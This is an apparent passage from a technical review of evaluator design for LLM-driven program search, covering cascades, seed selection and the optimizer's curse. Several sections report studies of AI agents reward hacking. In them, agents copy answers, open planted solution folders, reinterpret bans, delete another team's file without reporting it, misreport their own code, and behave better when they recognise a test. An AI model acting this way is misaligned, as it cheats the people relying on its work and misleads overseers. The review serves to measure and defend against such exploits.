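Chen and colleagues also varied the tone of the user's messages. They ran four agents once on each of three tasks, so each tone had only twelve runs.

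| Tone | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of first exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 25.0% | 19.67 |
| Firm | 58.3% | 8.17 |
| Urgent | 75.0% | 4.08 |
| Abusive | 41.7% | 12.17 |

Exploits appeared earlier as the user put more pressure on the model, but this effect partly reversed when the messages became abusive. The private results were best with the friendly user and worst with the abusive one. There were so few runs that the difference between friendly and urgent is more convincing than the exact shape of the curve.

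Instructions had a larger effect. Under the default prompt, all twelve runs were exploitative. The number fell to nine when the prompt added that the public answers were part of a held-out test, and to one when it explicitly banned using the answers for training, tuning or prediction. In one of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6 had to locate characters in old Japanese texts. It reread the statement about the held-out test and decided not to train on the answers, but then copied them into its submission, which had a public score of 1.00 and a private score of 0.01.

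That ban worked by naming the exploit. People who build evaluators often don't know what the exploit will be, and Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested how much an instruction helps when it is less specific. They took 89 programming tasks and added a folder named "admin" to each, containing the reference solution and the tests. Software watched the folder and recorded whenever an agent accessed these files, so no human or model had to judge what had happened. Five agents attempted every task under each of five prompts. These are the percentages of runs in which they accessed the planted files:

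| Model | No warning | Told to avoid hacks | Told to avoid a possible leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

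The first column probably overstates dishonesty. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid opening them, and in one final report Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to start again without them. But the figures are lower bounds on the total amount of reward hacking, because the software could not detect exploits that didn't touch the folder.

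A general warning roughly halved how often four of the five models opened the files, but Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them more often. In one run it considered whether using the reference solution was an unintended exploit and decided that it was valid problem-solving. Even under the exact prohibition, GLM-5.2 reasoned that an order not to read the folder's contents did not forbid running the scripts inside it.

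Warnings can also push agents towards different exploits. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the baseline prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest prompt contained a list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under it, and cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test infrastructure.

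An explicit ban therefore works well against a known exploit, but anyone who knows the exploit can usually fix the evaluator instead. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, that would have meant deleting the folder. General warnings are easy to add and worth including because they often help against exploits nobody has foreseen, but they can't prevent accidental exploits like the one in the tiling problem.

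### Exploits as examples

AlphaEvolve's prompts include earlier programs, so a successful exploit becomes an example for later proposals. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured the effect of such examples in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their submissions.

When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

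Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. Vaid's teams were not evolutionary searches, where selection would also remove low-scoring copies. But the result suggests that giving an exploit the lowest possible score may not be enough if later prompts still include its code. Deleting the exploit and its descendants from the database is safer.

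### Capability and newer models

The newest models cheat much less in some tests, which seems to contradict the correlation that Chen and colleagues found. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by an AI safety company in December 2026, reports how often agents based on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further results from the same test:

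| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its improvement on Opus 5 is probably real. Gray Swan also counts behaviour other than exploiting a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

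Both findings can be true, because a model exploits an evaluator only if it finds a flaw and uses it. More capable models find flaws more easily, but training can make a model less likely to use those it finds. A weak model that finds a fifth of the flaws and always uses them would cheat in 20% of runs, while a strong one that finds them all but uses one in fifty would cheat in 2%. Chen and colleagues compared models available by April 2026, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models with the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test were all later releases from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the difference may reflect how these companies now train their models.

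Exploit rates also depend heavily on the test, so no single number describes how likely a model is to exploit a new evaluator. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found no exploits by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Chen and colleagues' study, a group of Claude models that included Sonnet 4.5 exploited the public answers in 27.3% of runs. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on two other benchmarks. In ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification and a model can pass only by writing special cases for them, the models cheated on 78–100% of tasks. In EvilGenie, they cheated on at most 2%. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four in Roth and colleagues' own test and the lowest in ImpossibleBench.

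A low cheating rate may also mean that a model has recognised the test. peralice added one line to a task with a planted shortcut, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results tentative because they come from a couple of days' work. On peralice's unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan gives them the same score. In some runs, Fable 5.2 also described its solution using numbers that didn't match its code, so a model's account of its work is not a reliable check.

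*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures on how often its models treat a situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema points out that Anthropic does not report whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse. If models behave better when they think their honesty is being tested, they could misbehave more often in ordinary program searches than in published tests.

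Even a very low rate of exploits matters in a search as long as Klarna's. If 0.8% of its nearly 6,000 candidates had been exploits, there would have been about 48. The number for a given evaluator could be very different, because an average of 0.8% may come from frequent cheating in one scenario and none in the others.

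## Staged evaluation: what is discarded and what gets through

A longer search produces more exploits and takes more computing to score. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate. At that rate, one machine would need 68 years to test as many candidates as Klarna's search generated. An evaluation cascade avoids most of this work by screening candidates with a quick test first. The quick test's errors then affect the outcome even if the slow test is perfect, because a candidate that fails the quick test never reaches the slow one.

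### How a cascade works

AlphaEvolve's users can supply groups of test cases of increasing difficulty, and new candidates run at a small scale first, which catches faulty programs early. For the data-centre scheduler, a cascade could work like this:

1. The evaluator checks that the code compiles and returns a number, which takes about a second.
2. The simulator replays one hour of the Tuesday workload, which takes a minute. Candidates that score below a threshold stop here.
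3. The simulator replays all three workloads in full, which takes 100 minutes.
4. The controlling program stores the candidate and its score in the database. The user has to decide what score, if any, to store for candidates that stopped early.

OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, uses a cascade by default. Its three stages are quick validation, basic performance testing and comprehensive evaluation, and the user sets the threshold for each.

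Users set these thresholds very differently. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes a search for prompts that grade the work of AI agents. The search first tested each prompt by using it to grade one record of an agent's work twice. A prompt needed a score of only 0.01 to reach the full test of 15 records, each graded five times. The first test took 2 gradings instead of 75 and removed little besides broken prompts.

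*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used a stricter threshold. Its candidates are programs that select which parts of a long text a language model should drop from its working memory. Nearly all valid programs passed an initial syntax check. Each candidate then ran on 2% of a benchmark and needed a quality score of at least 45 to continue. About 30–40% reached the full test, which used 10% of the benchmark.

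A fixed threshold becomes easier to pass as the search improves, so the cascade saves less compute over time. *Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2026) used a relative threshold in a search that evolves parts of a route-planning style of algorithm that repeatedly breaks up and rebuilds a solution. Each candidate first ran for 500 steps on small problems, and had to rank in the top 20% of all candidates so far to run for 1,000 steps on the full set. This threshold rises as the search improves, but more than 20% of late candidates may still pass because the comparison includes the weak early ones.

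Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes three tiers. The first, *validation*, checks syntax and security without running the candidate's main code. The second, *verification*, runs the candidate in isolation and counts how many correctness tests it passes. The third, *evaluation*, measures performance. A candidate that fails validation skips the other two tiers and gets a huge penalty, such as minus a trillion, with zeros for its performance scores.

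### The saving and the loss

Suppose a search generates 1,000 candidates, runs a 1-minute test on each, and then runs a 100-minute full test on the top 10%. The short tests take 1,000 minutes and the 100 full tests take 10,000, for a total of 11,000 minutes. Running the full test on every candidate would take 100,000 minutes, about nine times as long. Even if the first test were instant, the cascade could not reduce the time by more than a factor of ten, because a tenth of the candidates would still take the full test.

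The saving shrinks quickly if the first test takes more computation. In a larger run of the search for memory rules, about 12% of the language model's outputs survived the cascade, and *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* reports a saving of about eight times. That figure is roughly 1 divided by 12%, which leaves out the first test, and that test used a fifth as many cases as the full one. If computation is proportional to the number of cases and every output takes the first test, the total is 20% + 12% = 32% of the computation needed to test every output fully, a saving of about three times.

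The loss depends on how well the first-stage test predicts the full one. Suppose the two scores follow a joint normal distribution, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. The best of 1,000 candidates has a full score of about 3.24 on average. To survive, it must get a first-stage score above 1.28, the cut-off for the top tenth. If the correlation between the tests is ρ, its first-stage score will average 3.24ρ, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). If ρ is 0.5, the average is 1.62 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the candidate survives about 65% of the time.

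| Correlation | Pairs of candidates that both tests rank the same way | Chance that the best candidate survives | Average full score of the best survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 37% | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 65% | 3.1 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 99% | 3.2 |

The last column is more encouraging than the one before it because, at a correlation of 0.3, the cascade usually discards the best candidate but often keeps one of the next few. Even a weak screen is worth using in this model, since the same 11,000 minutes would cover full tests of 110 candidates chosen at random, and the best of those would average only about 2.5.

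The model leaves out two things that make real losses larger. In an evolutionary search, discarding a candidate also discards any descendants it might have had. Quick tests also tend to be worse at ranking good candidates than at separating good from bad. If scores on the quick and full tests have a correlation of 0.8 over all candidates, the correlation is only about 0.5 among the top tenth on the full test. A screen that worked well at the start, when many candidates were hopeless, may therefore work much less well later, when most are decent.

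### Successive halving and Hyperband

People tuning machine-learning systems faced this trade-off before people working on program search did. Tuning means choosing settings such as the learning rate, and testing a setting can take days of training. *Successive halving* starts many settings with a small amount of training, drops the worst half, doubles the training for the rest and repeats. It can also keep the best third each time and triple the training. For example, 81 settings might get 1 minute each, the best 27 get 3 minutes, the best 9 get 9 minutes, the best 3 get 27 minutes and the last one gets 81 minutes. Each round takes 81 minutes in total, so all five take 405, compared with 6,561 for giving every setting the full 81.

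The first round can discard good settings if they look poor after one minute. *Hyperband* reduces this risk by running several tournaments with first tests of different lengths. One starts 81 settings at 1 minute, others start fewer settings with more time, and the last gives a handful the full 81 minutes from the start. This takes more compute than a single tournament, but nobody has to know in advance how long a useful first test must be.

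Program searches can't copy this exactly, because their candidates arrive one after another and each new one needs parents that already have scores. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) therefore saves successive halving for the end. Its system, EvalAlloc, evolves the code that surrounds a language model in an agent. It uses inexpensive tests during the search, then runs a tournament over all valid candidates to choose the winner. Before the tournament, it merges candidates whose code is identical apart from comments, so that a program with several copies doesn't get several chances at a lucky score.

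### How well cheap tests predict full ones

Researchers have studied quick tests most closely in neural architecture search, the automated search for neural network designs. Training every design takes a lot of compute, so they also use "zero-cost proxies", formulas that rate a network without training it. *Bi-EZP* (2026) uses a language model to evolve such formulas and selects them by Kendall correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A test that gets two-thirds of pairs (67%) right has a Kendall correlation of 0.33, but its ordinary correlation, shown in the table above, is 0.5. The two figures are easy to confuse when comparing studies.

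Tanveer (2026), in *LEVI*, uses a similar count of pairs to choose the cases for a quick test. The system scores a varied set of early candidates on every available case, then builds a small subset one case at a time. It favours cases that preserve the full ranking, separate the candidates clearly and don't duplicate those already chosen. With this and other changes, LEVI reached its best result on a question-answering benchmark after about 2,750 trials, compared with about 6,870 for an earlier system, GEPA. Because the subset is chosen to preserve the ranking of the early candidates, it may fail to separate later ones that differ in other ways.

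A cascade also doesn't need to rank all the candidates correctly, because only the top ones go on to the full test. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well quick tests pick out the top candidates on problems where a full test is very slow. To give two examples from outside its experiments, testing a charging method on real battery cells takes about four days, whereas checking AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication method takes less than a thousandth of a second. Janus has a language model write the quick tests as programs, adjusts them using the results of full tests and evolves them alongside the candidates.

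On three simulated problems, Liu and colleagues compared the initial low-compute test with an evolved one, using 40 later candidates that neither test had been fitted to. They scored the tests with NDCG@3, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a test finds and ranks the best three candidates.

| Problem | First cheap test | Evolved cheap test |
|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery quickly | 0.688 | 0.970 |
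| Managing queues in a computer network | 0.000 | 0.694 |
| Separating light by wavelength | 0.612 | 0.923 |

The first test for the network problem was useless for this purpose, even though the language model that wrote it had a description of the task. Choosing low-compute tests by their overall rank correlation, instead of by how well they identified the top solutions, cut the final improvement by 38% on the light problem but only by 3% on the network problem.

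With its evolved tests, Janus needed 59% fewer full tests on average to nearly match a search that fully tested every candidate. The reduction ranged from 17% to 83% across five problems, with three runs of each method per problem. But a poor screen can make a search perform worse than having no screen. Liu and colleagues also tried a standard statistical model that predicts a program's score from its similarity to programs already tested. In four of the five problems, the search using this model finished behind the one with no screen after the same number of full tests.

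A correlation measured once may not last, because the search changes the candidates. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with a fluorescent protein, using other researchers' brightness measurements of many variants. They trained a model on variants close to the natural protein and let a search maximise its predictions. As the search moved away from the natural protein, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9, a decline that the predictions alone would not have revealed.

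### Slow starters

Some candidates do badly on a short test because their advantage takes time to appear. Suppose one scheduler spends 10 seconds building an index of machines and then places each job in 1 millisecond, while another has no index and takes 5 milliseconds per job. On a short test of 1,000 jobs, the first takes 11 seconds and the second takes 5. On the full test of 100,000 jobs, the first takes 110 seconds and the second takes 500. A cascade that keeps only the faster scheduler after the short test would discard the one that is more than four times as fast on the full test.

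More seeds or more short workloads would not help, because the short test consistently measures the wrong thing. It also biases the search by eliminating every design that does extra work early to save work later, so after a few generations the proposer's examples include none of these designs.

In *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents*, Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues address the same problem in agents that build machine-learning models. The usual shortcuts are shorter training and smaller data sets, which favour models that learn fast at first and then stall. Their system tests every candidate under identical conditions and makes the test more thorough as the search converges. It set a record for predicting the pressure in a medical ventilator, but that result comes from a single run on one task.

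### Partial scores beside full ones

A candidate rejected at an early stage has a score from an easier or shorter test. If the database treats that score like any other, the rejected candidate can outrank one that got through to a later stage. OpenEvolve uses a metric called "combined_score" as a candidate's fitness if the evaluator returns it. Otherwise, it averages all the metrics except those it uses only to keep the database varied.

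Suppose the first stage replays a quiet hour, with a threshold of 0.85, and the second replays the month-end rush. One scheduler scores 0.80 in the first stage, so its evaluation ends there. Another scores 0.88, advances, and scores 0.60 in the second stage. If fitness is the average of whatever metrics the database has for each scheduler, the first gets 0.80 and the second gets 0.74, so the search prefers the scheduler that failed the first stage. Returning a combined score at every stage avoids this, as long as every scheduler stopped early scores below every scheduler that completes both stages.

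Partial credit for correctness can cause the same mix-up. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends giving 0.8 to a program that passes four out of five tests, so that its score reflects how close it is to correct. If correct schedulers are scored by the share of capacity in use, say 0.65 to 0.75, the faulty program outscores them all. Elsewhere, Google Cloud advises customers to keep correctness as a hard gate that no amount of speed can make up for. Scoring a faulty program as the share of tests it passes minus 1 achieves both aims. Passing four out of five tests then earns −0.2, which is higher than the −0.8 for passing one but lower than any correct scheduler's score.

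Google Cloud suggests giving invalid programs zeros for their performance scores, but these zeros need similar care. Google Cloud says that every metric customers return shapes the search, not just the headline score. If one metric is the negative of the running time, a zero gives a program that never ran a better score on that metric than any program that did.

Some searches avoid these comparisons by keeping partial scores out of the database. In the search for memory rules, only candidates that finish the full test enter the database, and a new one replaces an old one only if its full score is higher. Janus has the same rule, so it uses preliminary scores only to choose which candidate gets a full test next. *Verilog-Evolve* (2026), which evolves circuit designs, keeps a quick estimate of a circuit's delay separate from the measurements made with industrial software.

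EvalAlloc has to compare candidate agents that were tested on different tasks, so it uses regression to correct for difficulty. Suppose one agent solves 80% of an easy set of tasks and another solves 70% of a mixed set. If the average agent solves 85% of the easy set and 60% of the mixed set, the first agent is 5 points below average and the second is 10 points above.

### Luck that survives the first test

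When scores vary with the random seed, some candidates pass the first stage because they were tested on seeds that happened to favour them. If the final score includes the results from those seeds, it will tend to be too high for these candidates.

Suppose 1,000 schedulers are equally good, and their scores vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 3 points. The first stage averages four seeds, which reduces the standard deviation to 1.5 points. The top 10% will score, on average, about 2.6 points above their true value by luck alone. The second stage then runs 16 new seeds on each of them. Averaging all 20 results still leaves a fifth of the first-stage luck, or about 0.5 points. A team that compares this average with the score of the unselected starting program would report a false gain of about half a point.

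Leaving the first four results out of the final score removes this bias, and the typical noise in the average rises only from 0.67 points with 20 seeds to 0.75 with 16. Reusing the same four seeds in the second stage would be worse than either option, because the luck from the first stage would carry over in full to a quarter of the results.

Including the first-stage scores also raises the scores of weak survivors more than those of strong ones, because a weak scheduler passes the first stage only with favourable seeds, while a strong one can pass with average seeds. Reusing test cases has the same effect. If the quiet hour from the first stage counts again in the full test, candidates that happened to suit that hour keep their advantage. Even with fresh seeds at every stage, the top score among the survivors is subject to the winner's curse.

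### Why exploits gather among the survivors

A cascade rejects most ordinary candidates, but it may not reject any exploits. Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 is an exploit that always passes, and 10% of the others pass each stage. If every stage has the same flaw, the numbers change as follows:

| | Exploits | Other candidates | Exploits as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
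| After one stage | 1 | about 100 | 1% |
| After two stages | 1 | about 10 | 9% |
| After three stages | 1 | about 1 | 50% |

Each stage multiplies the ratio of exploits to other candidates by the exploits' pass rate divided by the others' pass rate, which here is 100% divided by 10%, or 10. A stricter threshold makes the exploits' share grow faster. If 0.8% of candidates were exploits at the start, the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table, exploits would make up about 7% of the survivors after one stage and 45% after two.

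AdaEvolve's transaction scheduler, which handled only 3 of 300 transactions, would pass such a cascade easily. Adding longer workloads as later stages would have used more compute without making the test harder for a schedule that skips nearly all transactions.

After the cascade, the search increases the number of exploits again by using high scorers as parents. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, a program joins the selection pool as soon as its scores are in the database. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, warn that a single exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. In their system, Vesper, a second agent reads the candidate's code after scoring and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper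 excludes the exploits from the pool of parents. They tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square, where more capable models produced exploits more often.

### Choosing the stages

Validity checks should come first, because they run quickly and a correct check discards nothing of value. A scheduler that crashes or leaves jobs out is useless, however well it would have scored. The search for memory rules repeats its checks at every stage, including a check that the candidate has kept exactly the permitted number of items. Repeating them helps because a program can pass a small test and fail a larger one.

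Performance thresholds discard good candidates, but how many can't be determined from the pass rate or the survivors' full scores, since the rejects have no full scores. One way to estimate the number is to give the full test to a few rejects chosen at random. With 900 rejects, promoting 2% means 18 extra full tests, or 1,800 minutes on top of 11,000. Each promoted reject represents 50 rejects, so if one beats the typical survivor, the best estimate is that the screen discarded about 50 candidates of that quality.

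If none of the 18 promoted rejects does well, as many as 15% of all rejects could still be good, at 95% confidence. After 180 promotions without a success, that limit falls to under 2%. Promoting rejects is therefore more useful for detecting a screen that has stopped working than for rescuing the single best candidate. Janus also sends some new candidates to the full test without ranking them first, in case all its screening tests misjudge the same kind of program.

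To stop exploits from accumulating, the stages must have different flaws. After the first stage in the example above, there was one exploit for every 100 other candidates. If the second stage passes exploits only 10% of the time, the same rate as other candidates, their share stays at 1% instead of rising to 9%. If it passes them 1% of the time, their share falls to 0.1%. Adding workloads to the same simulator can't achieve this, but a second simulator written by someone else or a trial on a few real machines might.

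A review like Vesper's is also useful because, unlike the score, it examines the code as well as the result. Language models make mistakes as reviewers too. For example, GPT-5.4 missed 15 exploits in Chen and colleagues' study. The review should still happen before a candidate can become a parent and pass an exploit on to its descendants.

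## Scoring by the best of several seeds

Testing a candidate on ten seeds reduces the effect of luck if the evaluator averages the ten scores, but increases it if the evaluator keeps only the highest. A team can also make ten complete runs and report the best one. A paper could describe any of these three practices as "ten seeds".

Suppose a scheduler keeps 72% of the data centre's capacity in use on average, and its score varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the evaluator averages ten seeds, the expected score is still 72 and the typical error falls from 3 points to 0.95. If it returns the highest of the ten scores, the expected score is 76.6, even though the scheduler hasn't changed.

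Reporting the best of ten runs is different because each run produces a different winning scheduler, so part of the best one's lead may be real.

### The expected maximum

The 76.6 comes from a standard result about normal distributions. The highest of n scores is below some value x only if all n scores are below x. For scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance that a single score is below x is Φ(x), so the chance that all n are is Φ(x)ⁿ. The derivative of this is the density of the maximum, nφ(x)Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹, where φ is the bell curve. The average of the maximum is therefore

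c(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

with the integral taken over all x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a general version that also covers the second-highest score, the third-highest and so on. For scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the result is

E[max] = μ + c(n) × σ

The two-seed case doesn't need the integral. The higher of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. Two standard normal scores are 1.13 apart on average, so c(2) is about 0.56.

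| Seeds | c(n) | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |

The last column is a common approximation and also an upper limit. For any positive t, the exponential of t times the maximum can't exceed the sum of the n exponentials of t times each score. Each of those exponentials has mean exp(t²/2), so the sum has mean n × exp(t²/2). Because the exponential function curves upwards, E[max] is at most (ln n)/t + t/2. This limit is lowest when t = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n).

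The approximation shows that the inflation keeps growing with more seeds, but ever more slowly. It overestimates the inflation for the numbers of seeds people use, by 40% at ten seeds and 21% at a hundred.

A search adds a second round of selection. Suppose it generates 1,000 equally good schedulers, each with scores that vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the evaluator averages ten seeds for each scheduler, the top score will be about 3.1 points too high. If it uses each scheduler's best seed instead, the top score will be the highest of 10,000 draws, about 11.6 points too high.

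### Why erratic candidates win

Best-seed scoring can make the search choose the wrong candidate because it raises scores in proportion to σ, rather than all by the same amount. This favours candidates whose results vary more. Suppose scheduler A has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 1, while scheduler B has a mean of 78 and a standard deviation of 5.

| Seeds | Expected best score of A | Expected best score of B |
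|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 78.0 |
| 2 | 80.6 | 80.8 |
| 3 | 80.8 | 82.2 |
| 10 | 81.5 | 85.7 |
| 100 | 82.5 | 90.5 |

B moves ahead when c(n) times the difference in standard deviations exceeds the difference in means. Here that means 4c(n) > 2, which already holds with two seeds. With ten seeds, an evaluator that uses the best score ranks B higher about 93% of the time, while one that averages the same ten simulations does so only about 11% of the time. The data centre can't choose which job lengths it will get, so B's 85.7 is of no use to it.

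In an evolutionary search, this preference also affects the next generation. With ten seeds, each extra point of standard deviation raises the score as much as a 1.54-point increase in the mean. An edit that lowers a scheduler's mean by 1 point but raises its standard deviation by 1 point therefore increases its score by about half a point, and the search may keep the edit and build on it.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, met this problem earlier. Henderson and colleagues examined how results varied with the random seed, settings, network design and software implementation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018). In *Let's Play Again* (2019), Clary, Foley and colleagues warned that choosing agents by their maximum score favours those with high variance. They trained three kinds of agent on five Atari games, with ten seeds each, and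 tested each trained agent over 100 games.

Their results also show that an average can be unrepresentative. One kind of agent averaged 2,425 points on the game Q\*bert, with a standard error of 54, but its scores fell into two groups and very few were near 2,425. Clary and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the whole distribution. For a scheduler, the average is usually the right score to select by if the managers care about total capacity used. If a single bad day would be very harmful, they could score candidates by the worst of ten seeds instead, which would give A about 78.5 and B about 70.3.

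### The optimizer's curse

Averaging doesn't remove the winner's curse, because a search still picks the highest of many averages. Auctions show how widely estimates of the same prize can vary. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million, according to the review that *Decision System Engineering* cites. One would expect such a gap if the most optimistic estimates had won, but the gap alone doesn't prove that the winners overpaid, since some may have had better information.

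The same bias arises without any rivals. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, studied a single decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. In an example quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, which is the c(3) in the table above. The decision-maker should therefore expect the chosen option to be worth 0.85 less than its estimate.

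The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the best one then often wins without luck. With two options and the same errors, the expected disappointment is 0.56 if they are equally good, 0.44 if one is better by 1, 0.21 if it is better by 2 and 0.06 if it is better by 3. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some simulated figures on this point, but the pattern remained the same. Program searches are vulnerable to this disappointment because many candidates late in a search are small edits of the same parent, so their true values are close together.

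### How much to discount a winner

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In the simplest version, the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and each measured score adds noise with standard deviation s. The best estimate of the true value of a candidate that scored y is

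μ + b(y − μ), where b = τ²/(τ² + s²)

This is called *shrinkage* because it pulls every score towards the average. The factor b is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. If the noise is negligible, b is close to 1 and the score barely changes. If the noise is much larger than the real differences, b is close to 0 and a high score is weak evidence that the candidate is good.

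Suppose the true spread τ is 0.5 and the noise s is 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.12, and the best of ten candidates scores 1.54 × 1.12 = 1.72 above average. The factor b is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so the winner is really only 0.34 above average. Averaging more seeds per candidate improves this:

| Seeds averaged per candidate | Noise in the average | b | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's true lead |
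|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.72 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.09 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Scoring each candidate on more seeds lowers the winner's reported score but selects a better candidate. A team that compares only reported scores would wrongly prefer the search with one seed per candidate.

To use the formula, a team has to estimate τ and s. It can estimate s by running a few candidates on many seeds. The variance of the scores across candidates is τ² + s², so subtracting s² leaves τ². In the example, the scores have a variance of 1.25 and the noise has a variance of 1, so τ² is 0.25.

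If every candidate has the same amount of noise, shrinkage lowers the winner's estimated value but doesn't change which candidate wins. It can change the winner when some candidates have been tested more than others. In the example, a candidate that scores 3 points above average on one seed has an estimated true lead of 0.6. One that averages only 1 point above average over 16 seeds has an estimated true lead of 0.8, so it is the better choice.

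*SAGE* (2026), which describes a system for finding better prompts, applies this correction to its own results. Chaining the measured gains from successive rounds gives a total improvement of 29.4%, but the paper calls this figure optimistically biased because each round picked its winner from several noisy estimates. The correction was large because the noise exceeded the true spread between candidates.

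*Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that choosing the best option and estimating its value are different tasks, and that the best correction depends on which of them matters. A team that is only choosing between schedulers can tolerate inflated scores as long as the ranking is right. But if it must decide whether the winner is enough of an improvement to justify replacing the current scheduler, it needs an accurate estimate of the winner's value.

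The formula also relies on the bell curve, so it can't correct the score of an exploit such as scheduler D.

### Seed selection on 2,047 data sets

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Simon Roth, 2026) has the largest measurement of how much people gain by picking seeds. Roth tested various ways of inflating a machine learning model's score on 2,047 tabular data sets, half of which had fewer than about 1,900 rows. The models sort cases into two classes and are scored by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

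Reporting the best of ten seeds instead of their mean raised AUC by 0.045 on average, and raised it on 92% of the data sets. That average gain is large enough to reverse many comparisons between models. But a second experiment, on 1,965 of the data sets, found a much smaller effect. It used logistic regression, which gives the same result for every seed, and random forests, which combine many randomly built decision trees.

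| Seeds tried | Gain for logistic regression | Gain for random forests | c(n) × 0.0105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

The last column applies the formula for the expected maximum with a standard deviation of 0.0105, and it matches all five random forest results. Roth instead fits a logarithmic curve with two adjustable numbers, which also works well over this range.

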